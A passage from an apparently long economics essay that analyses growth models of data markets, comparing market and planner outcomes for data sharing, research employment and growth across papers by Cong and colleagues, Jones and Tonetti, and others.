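Innovators' spending on data therefore cannot exceed $8.75, half the profit. Consumers' total data income stays below $16.25 per $100 of consumption, and d stays below 0.901 however productive research becomes. The market's d of 0.878 is already close to this limit.

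The planner counts the social value of a year's inventions, g/((γ−1)ρ), which doubles whenever growth doubles. In the market, faster growth makes each patent less valuable, so doubling growth would raise the total value of a year's new patents by only about 5 per cent. The increase is this small because growth, at 0.29, is already so fast compared with impatience, at 0.03.

### Why so few people do research

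Researchers and production workers earn the same wage, because people can move freely between the two sectors. The number of people in each sector is therefore proportional to what the sector spends on wages. Production firms spend $75 out of every $100 on workers and innovators spend $7.93, so researchers make up 7.93/82.93 of the workforce, or 9.6 per cent. In symbols,

l_R / l_E = (1−ξ) × [Γg/(ρ+g)] / (1−1/γ)

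The planner's rule replaces the private value in square brackets with the social value of a year's inventions, λṄ. At the market's growth rate, the planner's rule would give 1.61 researchers per production worker, compared with 0.11 in the market.

The market's rule also divides by 1−1/γ, or 0.75, which by itself increases the number of researchers. Markups lead production firms to hire fewer workers at any given wage, which keeps wages low and makes researchers cheaper to employ. Cong and colleagues still find too many people in production, although this effect alone would suggest too few. Cheaper labour raises the ratio of researchers to production workers by a third, but the low private value of inventions cuts it to about a twentieth.

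The paper explains the shortage of researchers differently, arguing that scarce data lowers their productivity more than that of production workers, which pushes people into production. The claim about productivity is correct. With 10 per cent less data, the same researchers would invent about 5 per cent fewer varieties, while production workers would make only about 1 per cent less.

But more data would move very few people into research. If a law required consumers in the market economy to share the planner's 9.03 units of data, the proportion of people in research would rise only from 9.6 to 10.2 per cent, far below the planner's 94.2 per cent. Even with unlimited data it could not exceed 10.4 per cent, because researchers' wages also have to come out of profits. More data makes researchers more productive, but the faster growth reduces the value of each new product, and the two effects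 nearly cancel. Inventions thus earn too little for those who make them, which causes both the shortage of data and almost all of the shortage of researchers.

The shortages of data and researchers multiply each other's effect on growth. The planner uses about ten times as much data and about ten times as many researchers as the market, and with ξ = 0.5 the two have equal weight in research. If the market had the planner's data but still chose its own number of researchers, growth would be 0.96. If it had the planner's researchers but its own data, growth would be 0.91. Either change alone would roughly triple growth, and both together would raise it to 2.92.

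### If the intermediary keeps part of the revenue

All these results assume that competition forces intermediaries to pass on everything they earn. Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* finds that competition may do little for consumers because data is non-rival.

A consumer can sell the same data to several intermediaries, so they don't have to outbid each other as grain merchants do for a farmer's crop, which can be sold only once. If they all offer a good price, she accepts every offer, and they compete to sell identical data to the same firms. This lowers the price that firms pay, and the intermediaries lose money. Because they foresee this, they offer consumers little. Ichihashi shows that the market can become concentrated, with high profits for intermediaries. If the firms that buy the data use it to extract more money from consumers, the outcome is the same as with a monopoly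 intermediary.

In this situation, non-rivalry would itself contribute to the shortage. If intermediaries in the baseline kept half of their revenue, people would share 0.62 units of data instead of 0.88, and growth would fall from 0.29 to 0.24. This would happen even if consumers owned the intermediaries and received their profits as dividends, because a consumer's dividends would not depend on how much data she shared.

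## When does the gap between market and planner grow?

The gap widens when research is more productive, the population is larger, people are more patient or data matters more for research. It narrows when people mind sharing their data more. These results come from the two rules that determine how much data each person shares:

planner: κd² = η + ξg/((γ−1)ρ)

market: κd² = (1−1/γ)η + ξΓg/(ρ+g)

The left side of each rule is the privacy cost. On the right, the first term comes from production and the second from research. In the baseline, the production terms are 0.1 and 0.075 however fast the economy grows, so they hardly affect the gap. The research terms are 0.056 for the planner and 0.022 for the market when varieties grow by 1 per cent a year. If growth were a hundred times faster, the planner's research term would rise a hundredfold to 5.6, while the market's would rise less than fourfold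 to 0.085.

### The ceiling on market data use

The market's research term cannot exceed ξΓ, so d stays below 0.901 in the baseline. The planner's rule has no such ceiling because its research term keeps rising with g.

The same equations also give a looser upper limit on data sharing, which holds for any η and ξ. Production workers always receive 75 cents of every dollar that consumers spend, so at most 25 cents is left for everyone who supplies data. With κ = 0.2, nobody will share more than 1.118 units for that. To get people to share the planner's 9.03 units, the intermediary would have to pay them 16 times what they spend on consumption, which is more than firms could ever raise from their customers.

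Solving the equations for different values of research productivity, ε, shows how the ceiling affects the gap. Research productivity and the population, L, affect d and g only through their product, εL, so doubling either has the same effect.

| ε × L | Data per person, market | Data per person, planner | Growth of varieties, market | Growth of varieties, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
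| 1 (baseline) | 0.88 | 9.03 | 0.290 | 2.916 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 14.5 | 0.596 | 7.52 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 42.5 | 3.05 | 65.1 |

When research becomes ten times as productive as in the baseline, people in the market share only about 2 per cent more data, whereas the planner has them share almost five times as much as before. Growth in the market still rises roughly in proportion to research productivity, ε, because the same researchers and data produce more inventions. Growth under the planner rises faster because the extra data adds to it.

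If research is very unproductive, the gap in data use almost disappears. As ε approaches zero, d approaches 0.612 in the market and 0.707 under the planner. The remaining difference comes from the markup, which makes production firms pay slightly too little for data.

The gap also grows when people are more patient. If the discount rate, ρ, falls from 3 to 1 per cent, the planner's d rises from 9.03 to 19.0 and growth from 2.92 to 4.33. In the market, d rises only from 0.878 to 0.894 and growth from 0.290 to 0.301. Inventions raise output forever, so their social value triples when people discount the future a third as much. But patents become only about 3 per cent more valuable, because their owners mainly risk losing sales to new products, and greater patience does not reduce that risk. The innovator's share of the social value therefore drops from 4.9 to 1.7 per cent.

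### When data becomes more useful

Cong and colleagues also ask whether an economy could overcome the shortage by getting more out of its data. They simulate the model over a range of values for η and ξ, the weights of data in production and research, and conclude that this would not solve the problem. Solving their equations for four values of η shows that market growth even declines as data becomes more useful in production:

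| η | Data per person, market | Share in research, market | Growth of varieties, market | Growth of varieties, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.756 | 13.2% | 0.316 | 2.910 |
| 0.1 (baseline) | 0.878 | 9.6% | 0.290 | 2.916 |
| 0.2 | 0.986 | 5.6% | 0.235 | 2.922 |
| 0.3 | 1.084 | 1.3% | 0.119 | 2.928 |

People in the market share more data as η rises, but fewer of them do research. The paper attributes this decline to production attracting workers and the additional data being too limited to draw them back into research. The equations suggest, more specifically, that research declines because firms pay for the data out of their profits. Each increase of 0.1 in η moves 7.5 cents of every dollar of sales from profit to data payments. Patents then become less valuable, and innovators can afford fewer researchers. At η = 1/3, no profit remains and research stops.

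This result depends on how data enters production. In one version by Cong and colleagues, data's weight in production increases as labour's falls. Firms pay for data with money they would otherwise spend on wages, and keep 25 cents of profit per dollar whatever data's weight. Raising that weight from 0 to 0.1 increases market growth from 0.316 to 0.378. The market still uses far too little data in this version, so the shortage is a more robust finding than the harm from better use of data in production.

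A higher weight of data in research, ξ, speeds up growth in both economies but widens the gap between them. When ξ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the amount of data shared, d, rises from 9.03 to 16.6 under the planner and from 0.878 to 0.973 in the market. The planner then shares 17 times as much data as the market, up from 10 times. Growth rises from 2.92 to 7.05 under the planner and from 0.290 to 0.425 in the market. Even at ξ = 0.9, the highest value simulated, d is only 1.06 in the market, compared with about 35 under the planner.

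As ξ rises, innovators in the market spend more of their limited budget on data and less on wages. The share of people in research falls from 9.6 to 6.1 per cent when ξ goes from 0.5 to 0.7. Under the planner, the share rises slightly, from 94.2 to 95.9 per cent, because faster growth raises the value of research by enough to outweigh the smaller role of labour.

These changes depend partly on the units of data. Suppose we measured data in units ten times as large, so that 0.88 became 0.088, and adjusted ε to keep the baseline growth rates the same. Raising ξ to 0.7 would then reduce market growth to 0.263 instead of increasing it to 0.425. The planner's growth would still rise, but only to 3.41. The gap widens either way, but we cannot tell from the simulations whether a greater role for data in research would speed up market growth.

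### When people mind sharing more

Doubling κ, the strength of the privacy cost, from 0.2 to 0.4 slows growth in both economies but brings them closer together:

| | Market, κ = 0.2 | Market, κ = 0.4 | Planner, κ = 0.2 | Planner, κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data per person | 0.878 | 0.618 | 9.03 | 5.66 |
| Growth of varieties | 0.290 | 0.241 | 2.92 | 2.29 |

Data sharing falls by 37 per cent under the planner and by 30 per cent in the market, while growth falls by 21 per cent under the planner and by 17 per cent in the market. The planner uses less data partly because each unit of data does more harm and partly because slower growth makes data less valuable in research. In the market, slower growth has little effect on what innovators pay, because their payments were already close to the ceiling.

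Cong and colleagues write that the market economy suffers from a "growth trap" of too little innovation, which becomes more serious as κ increases. The market's growth rate does fall as κ rises, but the gap between market and planner narrows. They suggest that methods such as privacy-preserving computation, which lets firms analyse data without seeing the underlying records, could lower κ and speed up growth. If κ fell from 0.2 to 0.1, market growth would rise from 0.290 to 0.348, while the planner's would rise from 2.92 to 3.70. People would be better off, but the market would fall further short of the planner.

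A change in κ affects growth in the same way as a change in research productivity. Doubling κ slows growth as much as making research 16 per cent less productive, because in both cases society has to give up more privacy for each invention.

In the model of Li and colleagues, where data also helps firms improve existing products, the gap narrows as κ rises, but for a different reason. The planner's growth rate does not depend on κ, because with less data the planner develops fewer products, and the additional researchers working on each one exactly make up for the missing data. In the market, when consumers own their data, a higher κ leads them to sell less of it. Firms then lose less profit to competitors and can invest more in quality, but consumers also earn less from data and buy less, which reduces profits. In the simulations, quality improves faster with κ = 0.2 than with κ = 0.1, so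 stronger privacy concerns speed up market growth.

### What is wrong with the baseline numbers

In the baseline, the planner's output grows at a continuously compounded rate of 97 per cent, so it multiplies by 2.6 each period. A period is probably a year, given the discount rate of 3 per cent.

Treating a period as a decade would make the growth rates look more reasonable, at about 1 per cent a year in the market and 10 per cent under the planner. But people would then discount the future by only 0.3 per cent a year. The gap would be just as large, because it depends on the growth rate relative to the discount rate, and changing the length of a period changes both by the same factor.

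The loss of privacy is just as extreme. When people share 9.03 units of data, it is as bad for them as losing 99.97 per cent of their consumption. The planner accepts this because consumption grows so quickly that the growth soon makes up for almost any loss.

Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the existing literature cannot determine η, κ or ξ. There is somewhat more support for η, for which they cite a range of 0.03 to 0.10 from Jones and Tonetti. *Generative AI Meets Data Quality* (Chang, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses 0.06 from the same source. Using 0.06 in the baseline would raise market growth from 0.290 to 0.303, so the uncertainty about η matters little here.

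### A case with 2 per cent growth

A simple way to make the example more realistic is to choose ε so that output in the market grows by 2 per cent a year. This requires ε = 0.2472, with every other parameter at its baseline value. The results are calculations from the equations of Cong and colleagues, who do not report this case:

| | Market | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Data per person | 0.816 | 3.26 |
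| Share of people in research | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| Growth of varieties | 6.0% | 36.6% |
| Growth of output | 2.0% | 12.2% |

The market's data shortage is now much smaller but still large. The planner uses 4 times as much data as the market, instead of 10 times, and output grows 6 times as fast. If everyone in the market shared a little more data, the benefit to society would be 3.25 times the loss of privacy, compared with 11 times in the baseline.

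The planner's choice still looks extreme. With two thirds of the population in research, consumption would initially be 59 per cent lower than in the market and would take almost nine years to catch up. The loss of privacy would be as bad as losing another 66 per cent of consumption. People who consumed so little also might not generate enough data to share 3.26 units each.

κ has no effect on the growth rates or the division of labour in this exercise. A different κ would require a different ε to reach 2 per cent growth, and the two changes would cancel out. Only the amounts of data would change, and they would change in the same proportion in both economies. The choice of units for data doesn't matter either, for the same reason.

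More surprisingly, ξ hardly affects the growth gap. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of ξ, with ε chosen each time so that market output grows by 2 per cent.

| ξ | Planner's data as a multiple of the market's | Share in research, market | Share in research, planner | Growth of output, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 13.5% | 79.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 10.4% | 74.5% | 11.7% |
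| 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.2% | 67.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.5% | 53.6% | 11.6% |

The planner's output grows by about 12 per cent a year even when researchers use no data. So the growth gap comes mainly from the low reward for inventions, a problem Romer described in a model without data. If research relies on data, the planner achieves the extra growth partly by having people share more data, and so moves fewer of them into research.

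The data shortage can still slow growth substantially. With ξ = 0.5, giving the market's researchers the planner's amount of data would raise output growth from 2 to 4 per cent.

The discount rate has a larger effect than ξ. With ξ = 0.5 and market growth again set to 2 per cent, the planner's output would grow by 17.4 per cent a year if people discounted the future by 1 per cent, and by 10.0 per cent if they discounted it by 5 per cent.

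These calculations cannot show how fast a real economy would grow if it used data better. They match only one fact, the growth rate of output, which many other models could match equally well. Li and colleagues warn that their parameter values are not a formal calibration to the American economy, and Chang and colleagues say much the same of theirs.

The equations also fix how easily researchers can replace labour with data, which may affect the size of the gap. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a similar assumption determines which tasks get more capital from the planner than from the market: those with little data if tasks are weak substitutes for one another, and those with a lot of data if they are strong substitutes.

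Romer's assumption about knowledge spillovers matters most. It allows the planner to turn more data and researchers into permanently faster growth. Chang and colleagues instead use a semi-endogenous model, in which firms also use too little data but consumption per person grows equally fast in the market and under the planner.

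## Why do some models find that market and planner grow equally fast?

Whether a shortage of data slows long-run growth depends mainly on how much existing varieties help researchers invent new ones. If they help in exact proportion to their number, as in the two-use model of Cong and colleagues, the market can grow more slowly than the planner forever. If they help less than proportionally, both usually grow at the same rate in the long run, but the market is poorer. Cong, Xie and Zhang made this second assumption a year earlier in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*. Jones and Tonetti also find equal growth, in a model where data serves only production.

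### Data in research only

In the 2021 model, researchers invent new varieties according to this equation:

Ṅ = ε × N^ζ × L_R^(1−ξ) × D^ξ

The exponent ζ measures the knowledge spillover. The two-use model sets it to 1, as Romer did, while Cong, Xie and Zhang use 0.85 in their simulations. At 0.85, doubling the number of existing varieties would let the same researchers, with the same data, invent 80 per cent more new ones a year. The growth rate would drop by 10 per cent, because the additions would rise by less than the stock.

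The population grows at a rate n, which is 2 per cent a year in the simulations. Data plays no direct part in production. The varieties are intermediate products, each sold by a monopolist, and a final producer combines all of them with labour. Output per worker is proportional to the number of varieties, N, so consumption per person grows at the same rate as N.

Each person's welfare at any moment is (c^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ) − d^σ, where c is consumption and d is the amount of data. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. It is 1 in the two-use model, which gives the logarithm, and 2.5 in the 2021 simulations. At 2.5, consuming 1 per cent more adds about a third as much welfare for someone twice as rich. σ measures how steeply the privacy cost rises with the amount of data. It is 2 in the two-use model and 1.5 in the simulations.

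### Why the long-run rate is the same

Dividing the research equation by N gives the growth rate of varieties:

g = ε × l_R^(1−ξ) × d^ξ × L / N^(1−ζ)

On a balanced growth path, g and the share of researchers, l_R, are constant. The top of the fraction must therefore grow as fast as the bottom. The bottom grows at the rate (1−ζ)g. On the top, L grows at the rate n, and d^ξ grows at ξ times the growth rate of data per person. So

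(1−ζ)g = n + ξ × (growth of data per person)

People's attitude to privacy determines how data per person changes. The harm from sharing 1 per cent more data is proportional to d^σ. The benefit is a fixed percentage of consumption, and its value to people is proportional to c^(1−θ). If θ is above 1, this value falls as people get richer, so they share less:

growth of data per person = −((θ−1)/σ) × g

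With θ = 2.5 and σ = 1.5, people share 1 per cent less data for every 1 per cent rise in consumption. Combining the two equations gives the long-run growth rate:

g = n / [(1−ζ) + ξ(θ−1)/σ]

With ξ = 0.5, this is 0.02/0.65, or 3.1 per cent a year. Data per person falls at that rate, halving about every 23 years. Total data also shrinks, by 1.1 per cent a year, because the population grows more slowly than data per person falls.

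The formula contains no prices, markups or shares of researchers, so it applies to both the planner and the market. Low pay for inventions makes the market use less data and fewer researchers than the planner would at the same income, but the percentage shortfall is the same every year. The market falls behind until it has so few varieties that N^(1−ζ) makes up for the weaker research effort. From then on, it grows as fast as the planner's economy.

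Any lasting change in research also affects growth only temporarily. Suppose research became twice as productive, while the share of researchers stayed the same and people kept adjusting their data to their consumption. Growth would jump from 3.1 to 6.2 per cent, but half of the increase would be gone after about 20 years. Growth would eventually return to 3.1 per cent, and the economy would have 2.9 times as many varieties as it would otherwise have had.

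An economy caught in the growth trap takes much longer to reach its balanced growth path. In simulations by Cong, Xie and Zhang, the lack of data delays its arrival by nearly 200 years.

Surprisingly, a higher σ in the formula, which the paper describes as more severe privacy concern, speeds up growth. The paper explains that people demand faster growth in return for the greater harm. The equation for data suggests a simpler reason. When harm rises steeply with the amount of data, a small cut in sharing is enough to restore the balance as people get richer, so data per person declines more slowly. If each unit of data did twice as much harm, as when κ doubles in the two-use model, long-run growth would not change.

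Xie and Zhang find equal growth for market and planner in their more general model too, again with different levels. The growth equation explains why if we write it with total data:

(1−ζ)g = (1−ξ)n + ξ × (growth of total data)

Factory data grows with output, so it can raise the long-run growth rate, but it does so equally for the market and the planner.

### Too few researchers and too much data

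Two economies can grow equally fast and still have very different living standards. The table compares a market economy and a planner's economy at the same date, both on their balanced growth paths. The figures are calculated from the equations of Cong, Xie and Zhang, using the parameter values from their simulations.

| | Market | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person | 3.1% | 3.1% |
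| Share of people in research | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Varieties (market = 1) | 1 | 6.1 |
| Consumption per person (market = 1) | 1 | 6.7 |
| Data per person (market = 1) | 1 | 0.48 |

The market reaches any given level of consumption 62 years after the planner. It has too few researchers because inventors receive less than the full value of their products and are not paid for the help their inventions give to later research. For the planner, 1 per cent more varieties raises output as much as 1 per cent more production workers, but in the market total profits are only a third of production wages, so there is much less money for research. If inventors received the full value of their products, 15 per cent of people would do research. Paying them for the help to later research as well would raise this to 20.2 per cent.

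Cong, Xie and Zhang stress the first reason and trace it to markups on intermediate products. The markups raise prices, so the final producer buys fewer of these products and uses more labour instead, which leaves fewer people for research.

The market also uses about twice as much data as the planner, which is the opposite of the result in the two-use model. The authors report a factor of four to five. They argue that innovators use more data to make up for the missing researchers, since the market has to grow as fast as the planner's economy. But no innovator is trying to reach a particular growth rate. The market also has far fewer varieties than the planner's economy, which makes it easier to grow at a given rate. If both had the same number of varieties, the market would need 3.6 times as much data to grow as fast.

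The equations suggest that poverty is the cause. Innovators pay people 4.4 per cent of their consumption for data, while its use in research is worth 25 per cent to the planner. If people were equally rich in both economies, this underpayment would lead them to share only 0.31 times as much data in the market as under the planner. But people in the market are 6.7 times poorer. With θ = 2.5, their need for money makes them share 6.7 times as much data as they would if they were as rich as people under the planner. They therefore share 0.31 × 6.7 ≈ 2.1 times as much data as people under the planner do.

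Although the market uses more data than the planner, people would still gain from sharing more. If everyone in the market shared 1 per cent more data for a year, with no change in the number of researchers or in later sharing, the benefit would be 5.7 times the extra loss of privacy. The planner uses less data because it also employs more researchers and has made people richer. In both models, innovators pay too little for data.

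With the other parameters unchanged, the market overuses data only when θ is above about 1.5. With θ = 1, as in the two-use model, being poor doesn't make people more willing to sell their data. The market would then use only about a seventh as much data as the planner, although both economies would still grow at the same rate. The welfare formula therefore largely explains why the 2021 model finds too much data use and the two-use model finds too little, and different spillovers aren't needed. Cong, Xie and Zhang cite several empirical studies that put θ above 1, which supports their choice.

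In an extension of the model, firms can resell old data to newcomers. Each sale makes it more likely that a newcomer will replace the seller, and each reuse harms the privacy of the people who first supplied the data. Long-run growth and the share of researchers stay the same. In one example, firms resell 92 per cent of their old data, whereas the planner would have them resell 53 per cent. Firms resell too much because they consider the threat to their own business but not the harm to privacy. If resale is dangerous enough to the seller, firms resell too little.

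### What a spillover exponent of 1 makes possible

In the two-use model, the population is constant and so is data per person in the long run. The right side of the growth equation is then zero:

(1−ζ)g = 0

If ζ is below 1, growth must eventually stop. If ζ is exactly 1, the equation holds for every growth rate g, so g can depend on the amount of data and the number of researchers, and a shortage of data can slow growth permanently.

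Small departures of ζ from 1 greatly change long-run growth. Suppose varieties initially grow by 6 per cent a year, which means output growth of 2 per cent in the two-use model, and data and researchers stay constant. If ζ is 0.85, growth halves in 111 years and keeps falling towards zero. If ζ is 1.15, growth doubles in 56 years and becomes infinite after 111. Economists call an assumption like ζ = 1 a knife-edge because the result holds only at a single value of the parameter.

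The two-use model also requires θ to be exactly 1. If people shared less data as they got richer, research would slow even with ζ = 1. With θ = 2.5 and a constant share of researchers, growth would halve in about 140 years.

These differences may matter less for policy over the next few decades than for the theory. Economies with ζ = 0.85 and ζ = 1 can grow at similar rates for a long time, and innovators are badly underpaid in both. With ζ = 0.85, a lead in varieties slowly fades, which lowers the social value of an invention. If varieties grow by 6 per cent a year and people discount the future by 3 per cent after allowing for population growth, this raises the inventor's share of that value only from 17.5 to about 23 per cent.

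### Should growth depend on population?

An exponent of 1 also produces the scale effect. In the version of the two-use market where output grows by 2 per cent a year, doubling the population would raise output growth to 4.5 per cent. A population growing by 1 per cent a year would double every 70 years, so output growth would keep rising. Jones objected to models of this kind in 1995. The 2021 model avoids the problem because a larger population raises only the level of output.

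Cong and colleagues still choose ζ = 1 because semi-endogenous growth ends when population growth does, which they consider a worse problem. In the 2021 model, g is indeed zero when n is zero, and research employment also falls to zero.

But this prediction concerns the very long run. If population growth stopped in the 2021 model and the share of researchers stayed the same, growth would take 50 years to fall from 3.1 to 1.5 per cent. If data per person stayed constant, as in the example with 6 per cent growth, growth would take more than a century to halve. A few decades of growth with a stable population therefore fit either model. A country can also use inventions from abroad, so the number of researchers in the world may matter more than its own population.

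A semi-endogenous model could have constant growth without population growth if data per person kept rising. With ζ = 0.85 and ξ = 0.5, 3 per cent growth in varieties would require people to share 0.9 per cent more data every year. Neither model allows this, since data per person falls in the 2021 model and stays constant in the two-use model.

Semi-endogenous growth does have the weakness raised in the reply, but that is not evidence that ζ equals 1. Jones's finding that ideas are getting harder to find suggests a lower value. It is therefore safer to conclude that a shortage of data makes an economy poorer, not that it slows growth forever.

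### Other versions of the two-use model

Cong and colleagues test their results with three changes to the model. In the first, data takes weight from labour in production. If data has a weight of 0.1 and labour 0.9, their equations give the following results, with the other parameters at their baseline values:

| | Market | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Data per person | 0.98 | 10.8 |
| Share of people in research | 14.6% | 96.3% |
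| Growth of varieties | 0.378 | 3.23 |

The market and the planner both grow faster than in the baseline because a new variety now has an added benefit. Workers are more productive when they are spread over more firms that all use the same data. The gap stays about the same because this change does not affect the research equation.

Under the second change, each firm's use of data harms privacy separately, so growth falls towards zero even though ζ is 1. A growth rate that starts at 6 per cent would halve in about 67 years. Cong and colleagues compare this case to a semi-endogenous model with a constant population.

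The similarity goes further if we let the population grow. With data per person falling at half the growth rate of varieties, the growth equation becomes

g = 2n/ξ

If the population grew by 1 per cent a year and ξ were 0.5, varieties would grow by 4 per cent a year under both the market and the planner. A different assumption about privacy would thus be enough to turn the permanent gap in growth rates into a difference in levels.

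In the third version, using data for a second purpose raises the privacy cost by a fixed percentage, and the gap between market and planner growth is permanent. The amount of data doesn't keep falling as the number of firms grows, so long-run growth still depends on data and research.

### Unequal growth with two kinds of research

Liao, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Creative destruction, human capital accumulation, and growth in a digital economy*, report that the planner's economy can grow faster than the market's even when both growth rates are proportional to population growth. In their model, research either creates new varieties or improves existing products, and each successful improvement replaces the firm that made the previous version. Both kinds of research use labour and data, and the loss of privacy from each harms people separately.

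Their formulas give different rates of quality improvement for the market and the planner. When labour has a weight of 0.7 in this research, the quality of the best products rises by 1.6 per cent a year under the planner and 1.3 per cent in the market. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to monopoly markups, to benefits from inventions that their owners do not receive, and to the price that firms must pay for data. The 2021 model has these features too, yet its market and planner grow equally fast. In a semi-endogenous model, a market failure that reduces research by a constant percentage lowers the level of output, but it would have to get worse over time to lower long-run growth.

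One failure in the model does get worse as the number of product lines grows, because researchers' pay for improving products falls further behind the value of their work. Their work raises the chance of success in every product line, but the profit equation counts the gain from only one. They therefore receive a thousandth of the profits their improvements create when there are 1,000 lines, and half that share when there are 2,000.

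The assumption that successful researchers earn profits from only one line is hard to defend, because they would earn profits in the other lines as well. It also conflicts with the rest of the model. The research equations and the profit equation require different relationships between the growth of varieties and the growth of data. Both can hold only if the number of varieties is constant, but it grows in the market solution of Liao and colleagues. If researchers earned the profits from every line they improved, the conflict would disappear and the market would have the same long-run growth rate as the planner.

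## What changes when firms own the data?

The firm that collects data usually decides who else may use it. Jones and Tonetti call this the default in the United States, in a column about their 2020 paper. Their model varies who owns the data and keeps the rest of the economy the same. When firms own the data, they use more of it themselves than their customers would like, but sell little to other firms because a buyer might use it to take over their business.

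### Own data and other firms' data

In the model of Jones and Tonetti, only production uses data. A firm's output is again its number of workers times its data to the power η, but each firm now has the data on its own customers and can buy a bundle of data from all the others. For example, Tesla learns from its own cars and could also learn from Waymo's and Uber's.

Let u be the share of its own data that a firm uses, and s the share that firms sell to one another. Since every unit of output generates one unit of data, a firm with output Y_i has

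D_i = [α × u + (1−α) × s × N] × Y_i

where α is the weight of its own data. Any number of firms can use the bundle, so the second term grows with the number of firms, N. The numerical example has about 100,000 firms, so a firm learns far more from the others than from its own customers, even when s is small.

More data raises output, which generates more data. Because of this feedback, output is proportional to s^(η/(1−η)), where s is the share of data that firms sell. With η = 0.06, doubling s raises output by about 4.5 per cent.

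Inventing new varieties takes labour alone:

Ṅ = ε × L_R

Neither data nor existing varieties help researchers, so there are no knowledge spillovers. The population grows by 2 per cent a year, and the number of varieties grows with it.

The privacy loss is κs²/2, with κ = 0.2, so sharing all data with all firms is as bad as losing about 10 per cent of consumption. Jones and Tonetti deliberately chose a high value. In an experiment they cite, most of the MIT students surveyed gave away the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza.

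Selling data also makes a firm more likely to be replaced, because its competitors learn more about it. The yearly rate of replacement is δ₀s²/2. With δ₀ = 0.4, a firm that sold all its data would keep its product for five years on average.

### Why firms use all their data but sell little of it

A firm uses all the data on its own customers because this raises output, while the customers bear the loss of privacy. To keep the model simple, Jones and Tonetti assume that customers don't respond by shopping elsewhere. If customers avoided firms that respected their privacy less, those firms would have a reason to use less of their data.

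Selling data is different because the firm bears a cost of its own. In their online appendix, Jones and Tonetti show that it sells data up to the point where

extra revenue from data = δ₀ × s × V

where V is the value of the firm. In the example, this happens at s = 0.128. Selling another percentage point of its data would bring the firm extra revenue worth 0.37 per cent of its yearly sales. It would also raise the yearly risk of replacement by 0.05 percentage points. The firm is worth about seven years of sales, so the expected loss is 0.37 per cent of yearly sales too.

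The planner would have firms share 56 per cent of their data. If all firms did so, selling another percentage point would earn a firm 0.08 per cent of its sales and cost it 0.52 per cent.

The planner ignores this cost because replacing a firm destroys nothing. The new owner makes the same product with the same know-how, and gains the V that the old owner loses. The planner therefore weighs only higher output against lost privacy, which gives

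s = √(η / ((1−η)κ))

Suppose hospitals train software to recognise skin cancer from labelled images. A hospital that sells its images helps its competitors make better diagnoses and may lose patients to them. Which hospital treats a patient matters little for society, but a program trained on every hospital's images is more accurate than one trained on a single hospital's.

When selling data is more dangerous, firms cut their sales by just enough to be replaced equally often. If δ₀, which measures this danger, were four times as high, firms would sell half as much data, and new owners would still take over 0.3 per cent of products a year.

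### Comparing four arrangements

Jones and Tonetti compare the planner's allocation with the allocations under firm ownership, consumer ownership and a ban on sharing data between firms. The figures below come from the 2019 working-paper version, which uses γ = 4, ρ = 0.025 and α = 0.5 in addition to the values already given.

| | Planner | Consumers own data | Firms own data | Sharing banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
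| Share of own data a firm uses | 56% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of data other firms can use | 56% | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| Products changing owner each year | 6.4% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Number of varieties (planner = 100) | 100 | 95 | 87 | 84 |
| Consumption per person (planner = 100) | 100 | 98.7 | 89.8 | 49.4 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 0.79% | 0.79% | 0.79% | 0.67% |
| Welfare (planner = 100) | 100 | 99.5 | 92.5 | 39.6 |

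A welfare figure of 92.5 means that people under firm ownership are as well off as they would be under the planner with 7.5 per cent less consumption. They consume about 10 per cent less than under the planner, and roughly nine tenths of that loss comes from firms withholding data. More privacy, worth about 3 per cent of consumption, partly offsets the loss, although firms don't withhold data for that reason.

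Firms' heavy use of their own data does almost no harm in these figures, because the model divides the resulting privacy loss by the number of firms, which is 100,000. The result therefore depends on firms hoarding data, and it is weak evidence of how much people mind when a single large company knows a lot about them.

The ban does by far the most damage. It leaves each firm with only its own customers' data instead of 56 per cent of everyone's, which is about 57,000 times less data for the same output. Raising that factor to the power 0.064 gives about 2, so output halves. If firms shared 1 per cent of their data, they would avoid more than half of the loss.

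The size of this loss depends on the assumption that data from each of the 100,000 firms is equally useful to all the others. A bakery would probably learn little from a car maker's sensor readings. Jones and Tonetti say that the model better fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, and that the example is not a formal calibration. In an industry with 100 firms, the same equations imply that losing access to the others' data would lower output by about 23 per cent.

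The ban also slows long-run growth, even though the model is semi-endogenous. When firms share data, consumption per person grows at the rate

(1/(γ−1) + η/(1−η)) × n

where n is population growth. A larger population supports more firms, and each of them can then learn from more data. Under the ban, the second term disappears, because firms learn only from their own customers and a larger population brings more firms but not larger ones. The same would happen if every firm sold its data to exactly ten others. If every firm sold to a quarter of the others, growth would stay at the higher rate. A semi-endogenous model therefore doesn't guarantee that data policy affects only the level of output.

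### Why consumer ownership comes close to the optimum

Consumers who own their data care about their privacy but not about which firm makes a product. They weigh the same costs as the planner and sell their data to every firm that will pay. Tonetti called this a "win-win situation" in an interview with the American Economic Association.

People still sell slightly too little data because, as in the two-use model, firms with market power pay only 75 per cent of what the data is worth in production. Because the harm grows with the square of the share sold, people sell √0.75, or 87 per cent, of what the planner would have them sell. Jones and Tonetti mention another distortion in their column, which is that inventors receive only part of the value of a new variety, so there are too few varieties. Together, the two distortions lower consumption by 1.3 per cent, but people gain privacy worth 0.8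 per cent.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining is easy, resources end up in the same use whoever owns them at the start. If people could bargain this easily over data, a firm would pay its customers to sell their data to nobody else. Each customer would accept, since her data alone makes little difference to other firms, and the data would be as scarce as if the firm owned it. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that consumers can't commit to selling to only one firm. Giving people ownership would therefore achieve much less if companies could write exclusivity into their terms of service.

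### How robust is the case for consumer ownership?

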